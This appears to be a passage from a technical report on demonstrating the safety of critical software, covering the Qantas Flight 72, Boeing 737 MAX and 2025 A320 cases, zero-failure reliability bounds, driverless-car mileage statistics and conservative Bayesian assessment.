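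This method filtered out a single false value, or spike. On Flight 72, unit 1 produced many spikes, and the computers filtered out nearly all of them. But one spike started the 1.2-second wait and another was present when the wait ended. The computers accepted the second spike, a reading of 50.6 degrees. They averaged it with the correct value from unit 2, got 26 degrees, and moved the elevators 10 degrees nose down.

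Airbus's safety assessment, which ran to more than 2,000 pages, included the failure condition of a false angle of attack causing a dive that the crew could not counteract. The analysts found only one possible cause, two units supplying false values at the same time, and calculated its probability as below 10⁻⁹ per hour. They believed the computers could cope with any fault in a single unit, but the ATSB found no evidence that anybody had formally stated this assumption in the assessment or the specification. The maker of the sensor units had not listed repeated spikes as a failure mode, and neither it nor Airbus had seen them before.

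Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing an earlier problem. It had first reused the A320's method of processing these data, but added the 1.2-second wait after a test flight in December 1991 revealed a problem with that method. The A320 has no such wait, and repeated spikes would not have affected it significantly. European regulators told the investigators that they would not normally have examined such a change closely. The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw by trying every type of input in every mode of the algorithm, especially at the transitions between modes.

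One event in 28 million hours corresponds to 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The ATSB considered the loss of the aircraft very unlikely, so it classed the effect as hazardous and noted that the observed rate was within the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A single event is weak support for that conclusion, because a true rate of 10⁻⁷ would have given a 23 percent chance of seeing no more than one event. There is stronger evidence that Airbus's own, stricter objective of 10⁻⁹ per hour was not met, since at that rate the chance of even one event in those hours was less than 3 percent.

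Nobody has established what caused the spikes. Sensor units of this type had produced them three times in 128 million hours, and two of those times involved the same unit. In 2006, that unit had sent spikes for half an hour on the same aircraft, with no reported effect on its flight path. Airbus issued new crew procedures and then redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit could no longer affect the aircraft's flight path. This was a correctness policy, and it did not depend on knowing why the unit had failed or how often it would fail again.

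### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to dpa-AFX's *Software-Problem verzögert Zulassung neuer Boeing-Variante*, software meant to assist the pilots had intervened too strongly in the controls. The software, called MCAS, adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high.

Boeing's engineers rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure condition, because they expected pilots to recognise the movement within seconds, counter it and switch off the automatic trim. The rules allowed a major condition to be 10,000 times as probable as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures did not apply to it. MCAS could therefore rely on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two.

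On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The false reading also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed displays differ, so the pilots had several apparent emergencies to handle at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the safety assessment in 2019 and found that Boeing's simulator tests of an unwanted activation had not reproduced these other warnings, and that the pilots in the accidents had not responded as the company assumed.

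The low hazard rating and the use of a single sensor both depended on that assumption. If ordinary crews could not reliably stop the movement in time, the condition was catastrophic and the design broke the rule against single failures. Boeing employees had also told the regulators that pilots did not need special training for the software, which made the assumed response less likely.

The engineers were comparing the sensor's failure rate with the wrong limit, so a more accurate rate would have made little difference. The sensor did not have to fail unusually often to cause the 737 MAX crashes. By Boeing's figures to the end of 2025, the MAX had 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures, compared with 0.08 for the previous generation of 737s. The worldwide accident rate continued to fall over the same period.

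Regulators grounded the MAX, and the US ban lasted until November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can no longer move the tail so far that pilots cannot counteract it with the control column. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator. As a result, the system no longer depends on one sensor, and safety depends much less on the crew diagnosing a failure quickly.

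### The Airbus A320 action of 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air when its nose dropped. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators (BEA), the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds and probably occurred during a switchover between elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). These computers turn the pilots' and autopilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces.

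Four weeks later Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes Airbus's alert to airlines, which linked the weakness to one model of ELAC running software version L104. European and US regulators issued emergency directives on 28 November. According to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, the European agency warned that in the worst case the elevators could move uncommanded.

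SDNA's *Σταματήστε αμέσως τις πτήσεις* reported that industry sources estimated the action covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. For about two thirds of them, the remedy was to go back to an earlier version of the software. Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα* reported that this took around two hours per aircraft, but that hundreds of others would probably need new hardware. Thales, which makes the computer, said that the computer met Airbus's specification and that Thales was not responsible for the software.

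The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause. The latest text of its factual report, reproduced by the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025), says Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor. Neither this text nor the French notice mentions radiation, an omission emphasized by passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus. Their complaint, described in AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, alleges that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during ELAC switchovers. No court or investigator has confirmed the allegation. The radiation and switchover explanations could both be right, since corrupted data might cause a switchover or do harm during one.

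If Airbus's account is correct, the false assumption was that the computer would tolerate corrupted data. The older software apparently did so on the same hardware, which suggests that the new version had lost or weakened some protection. In 2011 the ATSB had already called strikes by high-energy particles an ongoing risk for airborne equipment. It had considered such a strike as a possible trigger for the spikes on Flight 72, but could not determine whether one had occurred.

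### Where the arguments broke

| Case | Claim before the event | Where the argument broke |
|---|---|---|
| Qantas Flight 72 | A false dive command required two faulty sensor units at once | Specification: nobody had required the computers to handle repeated spikes from one unit |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots would stop an unwanted activation in time | Hazard classification, based on a mistaken assumption about people |
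| Airbus A320, 2025 (cause still provisional) | The computer would tolerate corrupted data | Probably specification or software design, together with an assumption about the environment |

More accurate data on component failures would not have made the safety argument sound in any of these cases. Airbus may have calculated the probability of two faulty sensor units correctly, but one faulty unit was enough to cause the accident on Flight 72. Boeing could have estimated its sensor's reliability perfectly and still have certified a dangerous design.

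Three well-known cases are not a random sample, and investigators write their longest reports about surprises. Still, the ATSB describes widespread agreement that when software contributes to accidents and serious incidents, the program has usually done what its designers specified, and the fault was in the specification.

### Two readings of the record

Many engineers see the record as evidence that rigorous development works. Boeing reports that the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60 percent between the decade ending in 2015 and the decade ending in 2025, while departures rose by 22 percent. Aircraft became more dependent on software over that time. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits both the new technology in each generation and continuous small improvements. Airbus told the ATSB that the A320, A330 and A340 have lower accident rates than earlier, simpler aircraft. The ATSB found no salient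 evidence that computerised flight control systems had generally fallen short of appropriate safety levels.

Sceptics can accept all these figures and explain them differently. Manufacturers change proven designs slowly. Airbus kept as much of the A320's flight control architecture as it could for the A330 and A340, so its engineers started with a system already in service. Pilots also prevent accidents, which therefore don't appear in the statistics. The crew of Flight 72 reacted promptly, which helped limit the first descent to 690 feet.

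Airbus and Boeing corrected the faults in all three cases, so these aircraft will fly most of their hours with better designs than the ones regulators first approved. A low accident rate over a type's whole life is therefore weaker evidence about how safe it was when it entered service, which is what certification is supposed to establish.

The cases support the sceptics on one important point, that modifying a mature aircraft can add a fault. Each began with a change to an established design: a revised algorithm, an added function or, on Airbus's account, a new software version. More recently, in September 2026, the FAA postponed its decision on the largest 737 MAX because of a fault that can disable automatic vertical navigation after an abandoned landing. dpa-AFX reports that the *Wall Street Journal* traced the fault to a software update. It appears far less dangerous than the MCAS fault,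 since pilots can land without the function and restore it.

Careful development probably explains much of the low accident rate, but nobody can separate its effect cleanly from those of having pilots on board and fixing known faults, because no airline flies a large fleet without doing both. This matters most for unfamiliar technology. Retraining a neural network may change its behaviour on inputs that the engineers never meant to affect, so the hours flown by the old version are poor evidence about the new one. If the network also acts too quickly for a pilot to intervene, the aircraft loses another safeguard that helped to produce the existing record.

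## Evidence from hours without failure

A long record without a failure is evidence that the failure is rare, and a simple calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. Engineers can apply it to aircraft in service, a program on a test bench or a neural network that has labelled every test image correctly. But the calculation depends on assumptions that often don't hold for real systems.

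### The zero-failure bound

If a failure occurs at a constant rate λ, the probability of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). At a high rate, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. An engineer decides how much luck is too much to believe in, usually a chance of 5 percent, and calls this figure α. She then rejects every rate at which the chance of a clean record is below α. The highest rate she cannot reject satisfies e^(−λT) = α, so

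λ = −ln(α) / T.

The failure rate is below −ln(α) divided by the number of failure-free hours, with confidence 1 − α. For 95 percent confidence, −ln(α) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is 3 divided by the hours. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6 divided by the hours.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the failure-free hours needed for targets down to 10⁻⁸. The table below adds 10⁻⁹ and the time 10,000 systems running continuously would need.

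| Claimed bound per hour | Failure-free hours, 95 percent confidence | Failure-free hours, 99 percent confidence | Time for 10,000 systems, 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 34 years |

Accepting less confidence helps only a little. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for a component, but even at that level, the 10,000 systems would still have to run for almost eight years without a failure to show a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

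The 95 percent means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor also needs a degree of belief about the rate from before the test.

Good systems can easily fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has only a 5 percent chance of surviving three billion hours, and one that is ten times better still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once. After a single failure, engineers can still support the claim if they leave the system unchanged, but the requirement rises from 3 billion hours to 4.7 billion. If they repair the fault, they have a new program and must start counting again.

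### Life tests and repaired bugs

Butler and Finelli asked how long engineers would wait, on average, for the first failure of a system that only just met its requirement. If the requirement is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, the average wait is ten billion hours.

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
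| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of fault-tolerant computers would rarely allow a test of more than ten copies. Waiting for one failure is still too short for a useful test, because one failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate. Every wait is a tenth as long if the requirement is 10⁻⁹ per hour instead of 10⁻¹⁰.

Testers repair a program when it fails and then run it again, so failures should become less frequent. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates it to the latest version. If the curve is right, engineers can estimate the reliability of the repaired program without testing it from the beginning.

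Butler and Finelli tried such a model on six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cuts the probability to about a quarter of its previous value. The curve falls below the flight control limit of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input once testers have removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug causes a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

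The model saves so little time because the last bug that must be removed causes failures nearly as rarely as the requirement allows. Waiting for that bug to appear therefore takes almost as long as testing the finished program. In this example, the model shortens the wait from 1.14 million years to 340,000.

The extrapolation is also optimistic, because the curve is steep mainly as a result of the first few repairs, which removed very common failures. Over the last three repairs, the failure probability fell by only about a third each time. At that pace, the program would need about 65 more repairs instead of 17. Nobody could check which figure was right, because a model that fits well at observable failure rates may be wrong at rates too low to observe.

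### The mileage of driverless cars

Road travel has a much less demanding benchmark than aviation. In 2013, traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, that is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about 270 times the aircraft figure.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to be driven to show how safe they are compared with human drivers. They used 95 percent confidence throughout, and for the last row they also required an 80 percent chance that the test would detect a real improvement.

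| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 percent lower than the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

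The first row applies the zero-failure bound to miles instead of hours. The second needs far more driving because counts of rare events vary widely by chance. A developer must observe about 96 deaths to estimate a rate to within 20 percent, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive the first distance in the deaths column, 400 years for the second and 500 years for the third. Showing an improvement of only 5 percent would take 215 billion miles.

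Human driving would also get safer in the meantime. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and much of the fall since then came from better vehicles. If a fleet took decades to prove that it matched the 2013 rate, that benchmark could be obsolete by then.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It also publishes the number of crashes it avoided compared with human drivers in the same areas, and we can calculate approximate crash totals from that number.

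| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 percent |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 percent |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles support an upper bound of about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate. The company reports its own mileage, but outsiders can check the crash counts because they come from reports it must file with the federal regulator. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used the same method on 56.7 million miles.

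Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, and it does not list fatal crashes separately. If there had been no fatal crashes, the bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate of 2013. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support that rate. According to Waymo (2026), the fleet had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so it adds around 50 million a quarter. At that pace it would take more than forty years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

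A large improvement would show up much sooner than that. If the cars had a fifth of the human death rate, 580 million miles of driving would give a better than 80 percent chance of showing that they were safer than human drivers. Waymo could cover that distance by early 2028. The billions of miles in the RAND table are needed to measure the death rate precisely or detect a small difference.

None of this evidence comes near the aircraft target. At 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 11 million hours. If a kind of accident had never happened in that time, the upper bound on its rate would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A fleet of this size would need about 360 years to drive three billion hours.

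The comparison also depends on which human drivers are in the benchmark. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people driving old cars, because it is meant to measure the effect on traffic as it is now. A study with the insurer Swiss Re used a stricter benchmark, drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers.

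Most of the remaining crashes do not look like software failures. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Any claim about a particular failure mode, such as the software misjudging a red light, therefore concerns crashes that will be much rarer than the totals.

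### Whether the hours are representative

The bound applies to the operational profile in which the hours were run. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as the recorded ones, and that a close resemblance is not enough. They describe software with a maintenance mode, which lets technicians inspect its internal data but stops it from doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. If a customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the customer will see failures that never appeared in the supplier's records, even though every other input matches.

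Ladkin and Littlewood's main example is an operating system with about 100 million failure-free hours, which seems enough for a function at SIL 3. But an operating system retains information over time, so everything it receives between start-up and shutdown counts as a single input. Hardly any of these long sequences will ever occur twice, and Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone would show that a new application will produce the same sequences.

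Engineers may not even know which conditions matter. In another case, developers assured assessors that they had deliberately avoided making their software depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Testing with a good GPS signal would not have revealed the problem, however many hours it ran.

Waymo's record has similar gaps. Its comparison covers city streets but not freeways, because the cars had driven too few miles there, and none of the cities has much snow. A car can also leave the conditions its record covers. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15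 feet. Two passengers complained of back pain.

### Whether the future resembles the past

Even a representative sample of past conditions can miss an event that has not yet occurred. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will have worked for 35,040 hours by the end of 28 February 2020, and it will fail the next day.

More copies would make this worse. A million copies started on the same day would accumulate 35 billion failure-free hours. The zero-failure formula would then give a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, well within the aircraft target, just before they all failed at once. The formula treats one system running for a million hours as equivalent to a million systems running for one hour. This is valid only if failures do not depend on the date, on how long a system has been running or on anything else the copies share.

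Daniels and Tudor's objection that most programs carry information from one run to the next applies here too. Ladkin and Littlewood agree that this is a danger but think more programs are exceptions. A reactor protection system, for example, may monitor temperatures for a short period, act if necessary and then return to a fixed starting state. Each period can count as one trial, provided that no information carries over to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood's position seems better for protection systems of this kind, but Daniels and Tudor's objection holds for an operating system that runs for months.

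### Whether the software stays the same

A failure-free record applies only to the software version that produced it. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change, unless the engineers can justify keeping the old hours. An airliner's flight control software may go years without a change, but developers of driverless cars keep releasing new versions. Waymo's published comparison combines data from all of the company's versions.

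Waymo has said its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week. If a software release stayed in use for six weeks, the fleet would drive about 24 million miles with it. If there were no deaths in that distance, the upper bound on the release's death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate. Serious injuries are easier to assess. Human drivers would have about five serious-injury crashes in that distance, so a release with none would very probably be safer than they are.

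Waymo's reasons for combining the releases are that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part and that recent versions account for most of the miles. This is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far, but the combined data is much weaker evidence about the next release. Waymo uses a separate safety case, not the mileage, to decide whether to approve a release before it goes into service.

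### Whether anyone notices the failures

Ladkin and Littlewood also require that every failure be detected. If operators notice only half of the failures, the real rate could be twice the calculated bound. A second fault can hide the first, and a protection system can fail when nothing dangerous is happening. Operators must still count these failures, since the next one may come when the system is needed.

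Comparisons with human drivers have the opposite problem. The US government estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. It does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police data do not count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. This makes the two sets of figures comparable, but it would apparently exclude the crash on US 101, where the Waymo was only an obstacle.

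Critics have called the RAND calculation simplistic because its assumptions can fail in so many ways. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Strigini (2025) accepts that the assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation because it shows how strong the evidence would be if every mile were fully relevant. If a claim fails even under those ideal conditions, the developer has been too optimistic, but a claim that passes still needs an argument that the assumptions hold.

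### Test sets for learned components

Developers of learned components usually keep some labelled examples out of training as a *held-out test set*. If a network gets all n examples right, its error rate is below −ln(α)/n with confidence 1 − α. This is the zero-failure bound with examples in place of hours. A perfect score on 10,000 images supports an error rate below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

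At ten images a second, a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour again means 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁴ failures per image, if any wrong label counts as a failure. Developers would need about 10¹⁴ independent test images without an error. Frames from the same video are not independent, so a million frames from 1,000 drives may provide little more evidence than 1,000 separate examples.

The other assumptions carry over as well:

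- The images must come from the conditions in which the network will work.
- The labels must be right, or the developers will miss some of the errors.
- The network must not change after the test, so retraining starts the count again.

Developers can also break the last condition without noticing. Suppose they test 20 versions, each with an error rate exactly at the bound, and keep any version that makes no errors in the test. Each version has a 5 percent chance of making none. If the versions' errors are unrelated, there is a 64 percent chance that the developers will keep at least one.

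The choice of images matters most. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, points out that statistical guarantees for learned components hold only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the system operates in conditions that the data covered poorly, the error has no upper limit.

Suppose that ten of the 10,000 test images show fog, and that the network mislabels one foggy image in five but no others. The network has an 11 percent chance of getting all ten right. Its overall error rate is 2 in 10,000, so the bound of 3 in 10,000 is correct for this mixture of images. On a coast where a third of the images are foggy, the same network's error rate would be more than 300 times as high.

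Dietterich recommends deliberately collecting data for every scenario in which the system will operate. Developers could then calculate a separate bound on the error rate for each one. For example, 3,000 independent foggy images without an error would support an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in fog, however often fog occurs in any particular place. These bounds would cover only the scenarios that somebody thought to include.

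### Targets that testing can reach

Many components do not need to reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour on their own, and testing them statistically can be quick and informative. Ashmore (2014), of the British government's defence laboratory, argues this in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He thinks knowing a program's failure rate to within a factor of ten is often enough to improve the design around it.

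In his example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and a third part can cause the accident alone. The mechanical part has a failure probability of 10⁻² and the third part 10⁻⁵. Engineers who treat the program's failure probability as negligible will spend their money on improving the third part. But if the program's failure probability is also 10⁻², the backed-up pair fails with probability 10⁻⁴ and contributes ten times as much risk as the third part. A modest test would be enough to reveal a program failure probability that high.

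About 4.6 million tests without a failure support a claim, at 99 percent confidence, that the probability of failure is at most 10⁻⁶ per use. Ashmore built a test system that ran and checked 320 cases a second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine would finish in under eight minutes. In a day, it could try every possible input to a small control algorithm, which would make statistical inference unnecessary. It is often difficult to write a second program that checks whether each answer is right.

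Protection systems suit this approach because they rarely act. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand at 95 percent confidence requires 30,000 demands without a failure. If each demand takes a minute to simulate, the test lasts three weeks. Testing for the 10⁻⁹ failures per demand once required for the UK EPR reactor would take 5,700 years at the same speed.

Butler and Finelli allow the same exception to their conclusion. They calculate the average wait for the first failure assuming each test takes a tenth of a second, again for a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours.

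| Inputs in real operation | Average test time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a tester can cover 600 days of operation in a minute. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the system meets the requirement, the tester would still need about four years of testing without a failure, which is three times the average wait. Butler and Finelli warn that a tenth of a second may be too optimistic, because slow systems usually do more computing for each input. They also stress that engineers cannot choose the input rate to make testing easier. A flight control computer, for example, has to read its sensors at least ten times a second.

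For software that runs continuously, Ashmore considers it barely feasible to demonstrate a failure rate of even 10⁻⁶ per hour, since this would take 4.6 million hours of testing. For a monitor that has to put a machine into a safe state, he suggests testing every input that calls for that action, if there are only a few million. This would establish that the monitor never fails to respond. Engineers must then deal separately with the danger of the monitor acting when it should not, which could be just as serious for an aircraft engine.

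## Combining operating hours with confidence in the design

Most safety cases contain both failure-free hours, which support a rareness policy, and proofs and careful development, which support a correctness policy. Bayesian statistics can combine the two kinds of evidence. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a degree of belief in each possible failure rate before the system has run. She then strengthens her belief in the rates that make the observed record likely and weakens it in the others, which produces a *posterior*. From the posterior she can calculate the probability that the system will survive a stated number of future hours, which the zero-failure bound cannot provide.

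### An even chance of doing as well again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much an assessor can learn from operation if she starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate. They gave every rate the same prior weight. When the system has run for t hours without failure, the assessor multiplies the weight of each rate λ by e^(−λt), the probability of such a record at that rate. Scaling the weights so that they total 1 gives the posterior density

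p(λ) = t e^(−λt).

If the rate were known to be λ, the chance of surviving s more hours would be e^(−λs). Averaging this over the posterior gives

P(survive s more hours) = ∫ e^(−λs) t e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s),

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. When s equals t, the answer is one half. A program with 1,000 failure-free hours behind it therefore has an even chance of completing another 1,000, one chance in ten of completing another 9,000, and about one in a million of completing a billion. To give it an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor must already have watched it for a billion.

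Littlewood and Strigini call this prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, rather unrealistic. They used it because a more common prior for representing ignorance gives no usable prediction when there have been no failures. The conclusion does not depend on this choice. With this prior, after t hours without failure, there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 3/t, which is the same figure as the zero-failure bound.

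They then considered an assessor with a real opinion. They described her prior with two numbers, a and b, which work like a record of a failures in b hours of earlier experience. After t failure-free hours, the chance of surviving s more is

((b + t) / (b + t + s))^a.

Suppose an assessor needs a system to have an even chance of surviving a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. A prior with a = 0.11 and b = 837 just gets her to 50 percent after the test. But with that prior she started at 45.8 percent, so the test added only about four percentage points. In a second example, with a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the test raised the chance from 49.9 to 50 percent. In both cases she had nearly all her final confidence before testing, so the safety case depends on how she arrived at that confidence.

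### What careful development is evidence for

An assessor's initial confidence usually comes from how developers built and checked the system. Littlewood and Strigini treat that process as evidence that the system is perfect, not as evidence of any particular small failure rate.

Proofs, reviews and coding rules keep faults out or find them. If they leave no faults, the failure rate is zero. Otherwise, it depends on which faults remain, because some cause trouble far more often than others. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Developers could remove a hundred such faults and hardly change the failure rate, while a single fault that causes errors more often could make the system fail every day. Similarly, if an assessor discovers a mistake in a proof, the true failure rate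 might still be anything from very low to very high.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, contrasted estimates of a failure rate with evidence of perfection. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, list two practical advantages of evidence of perfection. First, a fault-free system never fails, so the probability that a system is fault-free is a lower bound on its probability of running without failure for any length of time. For a protection system that will face 10,000 demands, a 90 percent probability of fault-freeness gives at least a 90 percent chance of no failure. To get the same assurance from a failure probability, engineers would have to show that it was no more than 10⁻⁵ per demand. Second, the probability of fault-freeness still holds if the operational profile changes, as long as the new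 use involves the same range of demands and calls for the same responses, whereas a failure rate would have to be estimated again.

Confidence that software has no catastrophic fault is not enough by itself. Strigini and Povyakalo consider an assessor who is 90 percent confident that avionics software contains no fault that could cause a catastrophe. They think this would satisfy the rule that such a failure should not be expected in the life of the aircraft type. But if a faulty version would fail catastrophically on 1 percent of flights, the 10 percent chance of a fault makes the average probability of catastrophe 1 in 1,000 per flight, which nobody would accept. The assessor also needs evidence about how often the software could fail if it does have a fault, and failure-free operation can supply it.

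### Assuming the worst about the remaining doubt

Let P₀ be the prior probability that the failure rate is zero. The remaining probability, 1 − P₀, is the probability that the system has a fault, and the assessor usually has no good reason to favour one nonzero failure rate over another. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore look for the rate that makes the final prediction as pessimistic as possible. They prove that putting all of the remaining probability on one suitably chosen rate gives a prediction at least as pessimistic as spreading it over many rates.

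If a faulty system fails at rate λ and this one has run for T hours without failure, its chance of surviving S more hours is

R = (P₀ + (1 − P₀) e^(−λ(T+S))) / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) e^(−λT)).

An intermediate failure rate λ lowers this figure the most. If λ were very high, the system would almost certainly have failed already, and if it were very low, the system would probably survive the future hours as well.

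Take P₀ = 0.9 and let the future period be as long as the past one. Writing x for e^(−λT), the chance of survival is

R = (0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

This reaches its minimum of 0.974 when x is about 0.487, which corresponds to 0.72 failures per T hours. The same result follows from considering 1,000 systems, of which 900 are fault-free and 100 fail at this worst-case rate. About 49 of the faulty systems survive the first period, leaving 949 that have not failed. About 25 of those, or 2.6 percent, fail in the second period.

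For equal periods, the worst case simplifies to 2√P₀ / (1 + √P₀). An assessor who gives the system only a one-in-nine chance of being fault-free therefore gets a worst-case survival chance of 50%, the same figure that Littlewood and Strigini derived from near ignorance. The table gives the worst-case chance of survival for other values, calculated from Strigini and Povyakalo's formula.

| Prior probability of fault-freeness | Future a tenth of the past | Future equal to the past | Future five times the past | Future ten times the past |
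|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 48 percent | 21 percent | 16 percent |
| 50 percent | 97.4 percent | 83 percent | 65 percent | 60 percent |
| 90 percent | 99.6 percent | 97.4 percent | 94 percent | 93 percent |
| 99 percent | 99.96 percent | 99.7 percent | 99.4 percent | 99.3 percent |

Along each row, the figure falls towards P₀ as the future period grows. Operating experience adds a lot of confidence about the near future, but hardly any about a period many times longer than the operation so far.

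The aircraft target limits the average probability of failure per hour, and the same worst-case reasoning applies to the next hour alone. With P₀ = 0.9, the probability of failure in that hour is at most about 0.039/T after T failure-free hours. This bound reaches 10⁻⁹ after 39 million hours, compared with a billion hours under the flat prior. The A330 and A340 together flew fewer than 39 million hours in their first 17 years. A manufacturer could not collect that much evidence before certification, although a fleet of 10,000 aircraft could do so in about 16 months of service.

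A prior that looks pessimistic can still give optimistic predictions, which is a reason to look for the worst case instead of just choosing such a prior. In an example from Strigini and Povyakalo, an assessor assumes that a faulty system is equally likely to have any probability of failure per demand between 0 and 1. She therefore expects a faulty system to fail on half of its demands, so a short run of successes almost convinces her that the system has no faults. With P₀ = 0.9 and 1,000 successful demands, she would put the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 at about one in 18,000, whereas in the worst case it is one in 38.

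A single failure reduces P₀ to zero, and because the assessor assumed the worst about faulty systems, she has no other basis for confidence in the system. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength because it matches what people do when a supposedly fault-free product fails. They take it out of service and repair it, or show that the failure had another cause or that the fault causes failures rarely enough to be tolerable.

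### Stating only the beliefs that an assessor can defend

The approach is a form of *conservative Bayesian inference*. An assessor states one or two beliefs that she can justify, and a mathematical proof gives the worst prediction that could follow from any prior consistent with those beliefs.

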